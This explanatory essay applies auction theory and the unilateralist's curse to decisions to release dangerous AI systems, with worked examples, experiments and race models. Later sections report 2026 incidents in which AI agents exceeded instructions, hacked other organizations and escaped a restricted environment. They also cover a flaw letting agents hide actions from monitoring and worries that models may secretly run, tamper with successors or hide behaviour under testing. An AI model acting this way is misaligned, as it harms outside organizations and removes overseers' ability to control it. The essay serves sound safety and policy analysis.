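| Explanation or hint | How far to lower his bid | The engineers' 1971 article warned the oil industry, but nobody could measure its effect cleanly |
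| Group decision | The right bid, which most members must find for themselves | The tests of bidding described here all took place in laboratories |
| Better-informed rival | What beating that rival implies, and how far to lower his bid | Oil leases beside proven tracts, where firms without a neighbouring lease bid cautiously |

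## The decision to release a dangerous AI system as a common-value problem

The selection effect can arise without an auction, whenever several people judge the same thing separately and the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, applied the idea to actions that any one member of a group can take, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Releasing a powerful AI system may be such an action.

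### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value tends to take it, so such actions happen too often.

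In their model, each of N people estimates what an act is worth to everyone and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the act is harmful and each person has a chance p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1. One person would make the mistake 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five.

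The same problem arises even when the judges are reliable. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten hypothetical organizations that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems, each with a 90 per cent chance of judging a proposal correctly. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will favour a given harmful proposal.

Nobody in these examples is selfish, and nobody's estimate is biased. As in an auction, the trouble is that the highest estimate decides.

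Bostrom and colleagues also take their correction from auctions. Like a rational bidder, someone who could act alone should assume that their estimate is the highest and work out what the act is worth if everyone else would hold back. If the true values and the errors in the estimates both follow bell curves centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could.

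| | Common-value auction | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | What the item is worth to any bidder | What the release is worth to everyone |
| Private estimate | Signal | Developer's own assessment of the system |
| Who decides the outcome | Highest bidder | Any developer willing to release |
| Bad news implied by acting | Rivals estimated less | Others chose to hold back |
| Price paid | The winning bid | None |
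| Who bears a mistake | The winner | Everyone |

### Five developers and one system

The standard laboratory design can illustrate the problem with exact numbers, though they do not estimate the danger of any real system. Suppose five developers have built equivalent AI systems, and any of them can release one. The release has a true net value to everyone, counting benefits and harms. Each developer has an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within 15 units of that value. The errors are independent, nobody has prior knowledge of the value, and every developer cares only about the common good.

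If the true value is −5, the estimates lie between −20 and 10, and a third of that range is above zero. If each of the five developers releases whenever its estimate is above zero, the chance that all of them hold back is (2/3)^5, or 13 per cent. There is therefore an 87 per cent chance that at least one releases the harmful system.

A careful developer considers only the case where the other four would all hold back, because otherwise someone will release the system whatever it decides. If all five use the same cut-off, the other four estimates must be below it in that case. A developer whose own estimate is exactly at the cut-off therefore has the highest of the five, which is too high by 15 × 4/6 = 10 on average, the same as the break-even shading amount for five bidders. An estimate of 10 thus implies an expected value of zero, so 10 is the correct cut-off.

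The table gives the chance of a release under this cut-off, the naive cut-off, and a majority vote in which each developer votes for release if its estimate is above zero.

| True value | Each releases above 0 | Each releases above 10 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 60% | 0% | 4% |
| −5 | 87% | 0% | 21% |
| −2 | 94% | 41% | 38% |
| +2 | 98% | 74% | 62% |
| +5 | over 99% | 87% | 79% |
| +10 | over 99% | 97% | 96% |

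With the cut-off at 10, nobody releases a system worth −5, because no estimate of it can exceed 10. The cut-off also lowers the chance of releasing a system worth +5 from over 99 per cent to 87 per cent. Slightly harmful systems are still released fairly often.

The developers share a goal and pay no price, so they can subtract less than the 15 that a bidder in a first-price auction would.

The cut-off does so well here partly because no estimate can be wrong by more than 15, so a very high estimate is strong evidence. Bell-curve errors have no such limit, so in the earlier case of five people and a true value of −1, the best cut-off reduces the chance of a harmful act from 58 per cent to somewhat under 10 per cent but cannot remove it.

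### What rational actors could achieve without talking

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse applies only to altruists who ignore what other people's inaction implies, though people often discuss it as if it applied to every group of altruists. Bostrom and colleagues agree but doubt that people can do the necessary reasoning.

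The post's example is a group of scientists who each have a private impression, good or bad, of whether publishing a risky paper would help the world. Suppose everyone with a good impression publishes. A scientist's choice then matters only if all the others had bad impressions, so he should stay silent despite his own good one. But if everyone always stays silent for this reason, he learns nothing from the others' silence and should publish after all. Since neither rule is stable, the post derives an equilibrium in which a scientist with a good impression publishes with a certain probability. That probability is about 15 per cent for 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, if mistakes in either direction are equally bad.

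These rational scientists publish a harmful paper 43 per cent of the time and suppress a good one 18 per cent of the time. Naive scientists would publish the harmful paper 99 per cent of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. Rationally holding back works less well here than in the example of the five developers because each scientist's impression is only good or bad, with no indication of how strong it is.

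The case for collective decisions is therefore stronger than the five-developer table suggests. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so, by just enough to offset the curse. They could share their evidence, correct their estimates, or leave the decision to a law, a vote or one chosen person. Even choosing that person by an irrelevant trait such as height would remove the bias, though the person could still make mistakes. American microbiologists acted collectively in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the next year could agree on safety guidelines.

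*Democratising AI* (2023) makes a similar case for collective decisions about AI, on the grounds that competition makes companies reckless. It mentions Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, who defended publishing his company's models as a way to spread control over AI, without saying who should make such an important decision.

### Experiments on the curse itself

The LessWrong post cites evidence that individual jurors take the unanimity rule into account when they vote and that oil firms bid rationally in federal auctions. But direct tests of the unilateralist's curse suggest that most people do not reason this way. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary ones with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while laypeople played economic games. In every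 case, the people who could impose an event on everyone had the same goal but different information.

People often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. Lewis and colleagues also found that people sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable, because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed too often. When only a few people could impose and they knew the stakes were high, fear of sole responsibility reduced the excess.

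In one game, one of two boxes held a reward, and the group opened Box A unless at least one member chose Box B. Each person had a private clue that pointed to one box and knew the probability that the clue was right. Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates this game using rough approximations of the data from Lewis and colleagues. In these approximations, the typical person chose Box B when at least 76 per cent sure of it in a group of three, and 77 per cent sure in a group of 40. In equilibrium, the required confidence rises from about 75 to 96 per cent between those group sizes.

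People in small groups were thus about right, but people in large groups made the same mistake as the students who ignored the number of rivals when they bid on the coin jars. If 40 people all act at 77 per cent confidence, they open the wrong box in 89 per cent of rounds when the reward is in Box A. At 96 per cent confidence they would do so in 6 per cent of those rounds, and they would still switch to Box B in 96 per cent of the rounds when they should. Raising the reward from one cent to a dollar raised the typical person's confidence threshold by only about four percentage points.

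Few companies can build the most capable AI systems, and their leaders know that the stakes are high. Lewis and colleagues found the least excess under these conditions. The comparison is limited, though, because professionals answering a hypothetical question risk nothing, and a company that expects a rival to release a similar system soon may feel less responsible for going first.

### Where a release differs from an auction

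Developers may rely on the same public tests and safety research, so they may make similar errors. If all five made exactly the same error, a system worth −5 would be released 33 per cent of the time instead of 87 per cent, so the example exaggerates the curse to the extent that errors are shared. But if all the errors were the same, a developer would learn nothing from its rivals' caution, and neither a cut-off nor a vote can correct a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose each estimate has an independent error of up to 9 and a shared error that happens to be +6. Developers do not know about the shared error, so their correct cut-off is 9 × 4/6 = 6, and at least one of them would still release the system worth −5 in 72 per cent of cases.

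A careful bidder among reckless ones keeps his money, but a careful developer is still harmed by a reckless one and can do little to prevent it. If one of the five developers adopts the cut-off of 10 while the others release on any estimate above zero, at least one developer still releases the system worth −5 in 80 per cent of cases. If four adopt the cut-off and the fifth releases on any estimate above zero, the fifth still releases the system in 33 per cent of cases.

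A company that releases first may win customers, investors or influence. It then gains from releasing even when others would do so anyway, so it no longer has reason to consider only the case in which everyone else holds back. This makes harmful releases more likely than the example implies.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human cognitive work. The winner takes nearly all the gains, but a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Suppose the prize is worth 10, a catastrophe costs each side 1,000, and its chance is 5 per cent whoever deploys. A company that expects its rival to deploy has an expected payoff of −50 if it waits and −40 if it deploys first. If the catastrophe costs 10,000, the payoffs are −500 and −490. Deploying first is still better by 10, so the larger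 catastrophe does not deter the company. Tan shows that a larger potential catastrophe also widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

The result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger. If waiting lowered the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 4 per cent, perhaps because the rival felt able to test for longer, a company that would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe would lose 400 on average by waiting and 490 by racing. The result also depends on what each company expects its rival to do. If the rival will hold back, a company in the first example gets 0 by waiting and −40 by deploying, so two companies that trust each other would both wait. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both companies waiting is a stable outcome, but argues that it describes the situation before a race has started.

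Differences in estimates can destroy that trust. A rival that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 per cent expects to gain 5 by deploying, even if no other company deploys. The most optimistic company can therefore start a race that others join against their own judgment. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that the others would be right to join, arguing that going fast in AI is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view.

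Companies that race only because they expect their rivals to race might be expected to ask for limits on everyone, and in 2026 some AI company staff did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. These appeals are weak evidence of what companies would accept, since a company may benefit when its competitors slow down. Kagel and Levin raised the same suspicion about the oil engineers' 1971 warning.

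Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example of how little one company's refusal may achieve. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department cut back its use of them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The case illustrates the winner's curse only imperfectly, because OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns and a contract brings private gains.

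The remedy depends on why a company releases a dangerous system. Understanding the selection effect would help companies that misjudge a release because they ignore it. Companies that agree a release is dangerous but fear losing the race need a binding agreement or different incentives. Tan suggests making whoever deploys the system liable for the harm, or sharing the prize.

Developers may disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. Experiments in which people were unsure of a probability give mixed evidence on how well developers would judge this. Bidders in the common-probability auctions came close to equilibrium, but people in the two-box game imposed too often.

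Estimates of rare events are often wrong by a multiple, which makes the selection effect larger. Suppose a release brings benefits of 10, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and its true chance is 1.5 per cent, so the release is worth −5. A naive developer releases if it puts the chance below 1 per cent. If each of the five developers' estimates can be up to ten times too high or too low, with every such multiple equally likely on a logarithmic scale, at least one developer releases the system 93 per cent of the time. When a developer holds the lowest of the five estimates, the true chance is on average about 5.5 times that estimate. The developer should therefore release only if its estimate is below about 0.18 per cent, which would cut the chance of a harmful release to about 20 per cent. To set this threshold, developers would need to know how wrong their estimates could be, which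 is hard to judge for an event that has never happened.

### Objections to deferring to the group

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that people who act against prevailing opinion have usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile attack warning to be false. Most people already feel strong pressure to conform, so a general rule of deferring to others would slow progress. The post recommends arguing about the specific harms of an act instead.

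Bostrom and colleagues consider cases in which a lone dissenter seems to have been right, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They caution that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They add that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference, but that this deference has probably weakened in science.

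The disagreement is partly about prior knowledge, which the five-developer example assumes developers don't have. Suppose that of every 100 possible systems, 95 are worth +5 and 5 are worth −5. Releasing on any estimate above zero would yield a total of about 451, compared with about 412 for the cut-off of 10, which blocks too many good systems. The critics are right if harmful systems are that rare and their harm is no larger than the benefit of a good system. A record of mostly beneficial inventions does not show that this is true of a technology whose worst harm could far exceed its usual benefit.

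Comments on the post also object that the model requires everyone to want the same thing. Semmelweis's opponents may have misjudged the evidence, but Ellsberg's colleagues were involved in the conduct he exposed. Companies with different values or commercial interests don't meet this condition either, so a rival's inaction may reflect its interests and be weak evidence of danger.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that society already manages many such situations. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch any danger. Individual caution matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and Armstrong thought all three applied to future AI. By his reasoning, a company can rely less on its own caution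 if it releases a system in stages and can withdraw it. If it publishes the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy them and no later stage can undo a mistake.

Giving more people the power to stop a release creates the opposite error, blocking systems that would be beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when any member of a group can block an action, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If five regulators each had a veto and used it whenever their estimate was below zero, they would block a system worth +5 87 per cent of the time. To avoid this, each would have to approve any system they estimated to be worth more than −10.

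## Whether AI developers get the feedback that taught laboratory bidders

The developers in the five-developer example decide only once, so they have no chance to learn. Real companies release one system after another, much as the students bid in a series of auctions. The students improved, but the experimenters had arranged the conditions that helped them do so. The table compares those conditions with a developer's situation, first for current systems and then for a system whose failure nobody could undo.

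| Condition | Student bidders | Developers, current systems | Developers, irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rounds | Up to 66 auctions | Several releases a year, many thousands of tests | None after the failure |
| Quick, full results | Every bid and the true value, at once | Often months late, and incomplete | Too late to use |
| Survivable losses | Usually, if the starting balance was large enough | Yes, so far | No |
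| Stable task | Same rules and error range | Each model differs from the last | Differs most |
| Careless participants leave | Through bankruptcy | Not so far | Careful ones suffer too |

### How far current systems meet the conditions

Developers get a lot of practice. The California television station KTVU reports in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before announcing in July 2026 that its systems had hacked three organizations.

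But practice teaches little about rare disasters. In the earlier example, a release was worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe was below 1 per cent. A developer relying only on its own record would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was that low. After 20 such releases, it could rule out only chances above about 14 per cent. Both figures assume that every release is equally dangerous, which is unlikely when each system is more capable than the last.

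Results also arrive late. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, and only after a newspaper inquired. Some results may never arrive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Laboratory bidders don't face these gaps when the experimenter posts every signal and bid.

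The feedback is also one-sided, because a company that holds a system back sees what it lost by waiting but never sees the harm it may have prevented. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Buyers in the takeover task faced the same problem, since each refusal suggested that they should have offered more.

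AI companies have survived their losses so far, partly because others bore some of them. Students who overbid paid out of their own balances, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face was the victim. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, so the company did bear some loss. Students whose losses might never count overbid more than students who paid every time, so a company that bears only part of the damage may also learn less from it.

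The task also changes. Students who had learned to make money against three rivals lost money against six, although only the number of bidders had changed. A developer faces a new system each time, and the systems may be changing faster. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) mentions a METR study which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

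The incidents have not driven any major developer out of the market either. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a record stock-market listing in November, less than four months after disclosing that its systems had hacked three organizations. UNN describes investors who want new models as quickly as possible, so competition could drive out cautious companies before careless ones.

### The argument that there is only one chance

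In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue against relying on experience. They expect a far more capable AI to pursue goals its makers did not intend, and to be able to kill everyone in the process. *More Was Possible*, a critical review in Asterisk, says they reason that the AI would be alien, not malicious, and that keeping humans alive would not be the most efficient way for it to get what it wanted.

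The book's claim about learning is narrower. Before some point, developers can see a system fail, switch it off and try again. After that point, the system can stop them from doing so. Safety methods must therefore work the first time they are needed after that point, although people can test them only before it. The book compares this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

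A common reply is that AI improves gradually, so nobody will have to jump from one situation to the other. In the comments on the LessWrong post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the argument answers that however small the steps, developers must still apply lessons from failures they could observe to a case in which "failure kills the observer".

This argument needs only a type of failure that leaves nobody able to correct it and a reason to think that earlier lessons will not carry over, not a sudden leap in ability. The auction experiments give some support to the second requirement. The construction executives' experience did not carry over to unfamiliar rules, though the card dealers' caution did. The experiments cannot show whether lessons about AI systems will carry over.

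Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the premises in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objecting that the book relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. If no behaviour of present systems could count against the theory, nobody can test it before the event it predicts. This is a fair complaint about the book's confidence, but a weaker reply to the claim about learning, because the lack of a test beforehand is what that claim describes.

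### The argument that small failures teach in time

OpenAI has argued the opposite in several statements. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it says it releases less powerful versions first to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. OpenAI therefore accepts that a single attempt would be dangerous and proposes to avoid needing one.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive at a single moment. On that view, developers could only practise for that moment and treat weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this approach to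 releasing systems iterative deployment.

The best argument for this policy is that it moves mistakes to a time when they do little harm, as the extra $5 in starting money did for the students who stayed in the auction long enough to learn. OpenAI also reports some evidence for it. After one of its models behaved badly in internal use, the company built tests from those failures and found that better results on the tests led to safer behaviour once the model was in use. This is the company's account of its own system, and it concerns failures similar to those it had already seen.

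Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the history in this statement. He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, so caution and learning from deployment had gone together. Fortune (2025) reports that he also thought the statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If a company may release whenever nobody can prove danger, the most optimistic company will usually decide for everyone.

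Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, rather than being fixed. In the laboratory, by contrast, the experimenter fixes the item's value before anyone bids, and bidders cannot raise it by being careful. But a developer that can lower the risk must still estimate how far it has done so, and that estimate, like a bidder's, can be too optimistic.

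Both sides agree that people learn from failures they survive. They mainly disagree about whether those lessons will apply to a failure they might not survive, and neither side can settle this by waiting. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote for governments, calls this sort of problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late.

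### What happened in 2026

Incidents in 2026 are a partial test of whether developers learn from experience. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, mostly during cybersecurity tests. In late September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer.

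The companies responded by stopping some of their work. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had halted development of its models twice in three months and expected to do so again. Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Days after its second halt, OpenAI stopped the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

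In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He argued that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This is sensible advice, because bidders in Armantier's auctions learned faster when they could see their rivals' results. It is hard to tell whether companies followed it, because Anthropic paused after its own incidents as well as OpenAI's.

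Despite the July halt, an OpenAI research model exploited a different weakness in September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after announcing a pause. The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the separate weaknesses they had reported. OpenAI seems to have learned about particular weaknesses faster than it learned to prevent new ones, though a few months is a short time to judge by.

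Companies that search harder will find more incidents, so a rising number does not prove that agents are behaving worse. After July, OpenAI began a broad review of what its agents had done, and it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity.

Anthropic's decision in November is better evidence of learning because it did not follow a loss. A bidder who understands the selection effect likewise lowers his bid before losing money. Amodei announced that the company would delay the start of training its next model from November to January, to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

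Tech Trenches doubts that the delay shows much restraint. Outsiders never saw the original date and cannot see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the October filing for its stock-market listing. It kept releasing commercial models, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, although an index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, but the delay seems to have cost it little.

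The events of 2026 fit both positions. Dangerous behaviour appeared while companies could still stop it, and they did, as OpenAI predicts in its policy. But people could still switch the agents off in every case, so none of these events tested the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

### What a small failure teaches about a large one

Research on near misses helps explain why companies may learn too little from such incidents. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events in which chance helped prevent a failure. They argue that organizations have trouble learning from these events because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards.

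In one of their studies, people rated the manager of a space mission whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. The participants, who included NASA staff, contractors and students, rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, though only luck separated the near miss from failure. In later studies, people made a risky choice after seeing data on past failures. Those who also read an extra paragraph about near misses chose the riskier option more often.

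Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not happen take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for hurricanes and oil drilling.

Amodei tries to encourage the second interpretation. He writes that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that more capable, similarly misaligned agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This guess about a trend assumes that developers will not have corrected the misalignment by then.

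Unlike a hurricane that happens to turn away, the attack may have done little damage because the agents lacked ability, which companies are working to increase. If so, companies cannot count on the same protection next time, and even hundreds of harmless incidents would be poor evidence of safety.

In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, first published in 1991, March, Sproull and Tamuz describe how organizations with little experience to learn from examine a single event in detail and imagine how it might have ended differently. They also noticed that near accidents are ambiguous. A pilot who narrowly avoids a collision has evidence both that flying is dangerous and that pilots can handle the danger. People who have to agree on one interpretation may settle on one that suits them.

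*Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* (2025) explains that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use near misses to find weak procedures before an accident happens. Hospitals can do the same without harming patients, according to *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* (2022), which adds that near misses are harder to learn from than events that cause injury. These industries repeat similar operations many times, so one flight resembles the next far more than a new AI model resembles its predecessor.

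Even a real loss may not make people careful for long. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (2023) describes experiments in which people choose repeatedly between options and tend to pick whatever worked best in the most similar past situations. Few past situations resemble the one just after a rare loss, so people may be relying on fewer than five experiences and can give too little weight to the chance of another loss. No one has shown that companies behave this way, but the result is a reason not to base safety decisions on how people feel after the latest incident.

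Developers can learn a lot from an incident about how something went wrong. One attack may be enough to show that agents will attack systems they were not asked to attack, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a larger failure would occur or whether the same precautions would prevent it.

### Substitutes for experience

A developer that cannot learn by failing can still use other methods. The auction experiments are relevant to four of them, though the experiments put only the bidders at risk.

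A bidder can work out x − ε before the auction begins, and a developer can decide in advance what evidence would make it stop. The five-developer example supports setting such a threshold, but only if developers know how large their errors can be and keep to the threshold. Students who knew what a lottery ticket was worth still overpaid for it, so knowing the right limit may not be enough.

Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay shows that the company may still choose to wait, but its policy does not bind it if it can rewrite the limit when rivals get close.

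Amodei now wants the law to set limits. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on his proposals, says authorities could block the training or deployment of models that failed safety standards matched to their abilities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also proposed requiring safeguards before systems pass successive levels of capability, and common standards so careful companies would not lose out. A limit that binds every company removes much of the pressure to beat a rival, but regulators would still have to choose the right level without having seen the failure it is meant to prevent.

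An outside evaluator's estimate has an advantage over a developer's because it hasn't been selected for being the most optimistic. In ascending auctions, announcing the lowest signal seemed to help beginners, though the evidence was weak. METR and Redwood's review supports outside evaluation more directly, since they found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems and hopes to do this kind of work, recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*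 reports that METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions such as customer data.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises these commitments but thinks companies are not giving the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. He adds that a company could easily write a risk report that met a legal requirement but revealed little.

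The selection effect can return if a company chooses its own evaluator. Suppose five evaluators value a release with independent errors of up to 15 units, and the company publishes only the most favourable report. That report will be 10 units too high on average, the same as the highest of the five developers' estimates. This doesn't happen if METR publishes its findings whatever they are and the company cannot replace it with a friendlier evaluator.

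Averaging developers' risk estimates uses more of the information in them than a vote does. If the five developers in the earlier example shared their estimates and released only when the average was above zero, they would release the system worth −5 about 10 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as under a majority vote. They would still release a system worth +5 about 90 per cent of the time.

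The arithmetic assumes that companies report honestly and that their errors are independent, but rivals have reasons not to be honest. The auction experiments are not encouraging either, since groups that had to pool separate information did no better than people bidding alone. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

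Contractors can withdraw some mistaken bids, though no experiment has measured how much this helps them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can likewise switch it off, unless it has published the weights. But withdrawing a public release does not undo what happened inside the company before it. Apollo Research warns that, long before release, a misaligned model might secretly start running on its developer's computers or tamper with the training of its successor.

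A waiting period could help developers catch some of these problems earlier. Anthropic is testing a rule against using a new leading model to make later models more capable until 14 days after training ends, which gives researchers time to study it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the gap to competitive pressure. Longer waits would put developers closer to the position of the students, who saw the results of one round before the next began. Developers would still miss any behaviour that a model hides because it recognizes that it is being tested.
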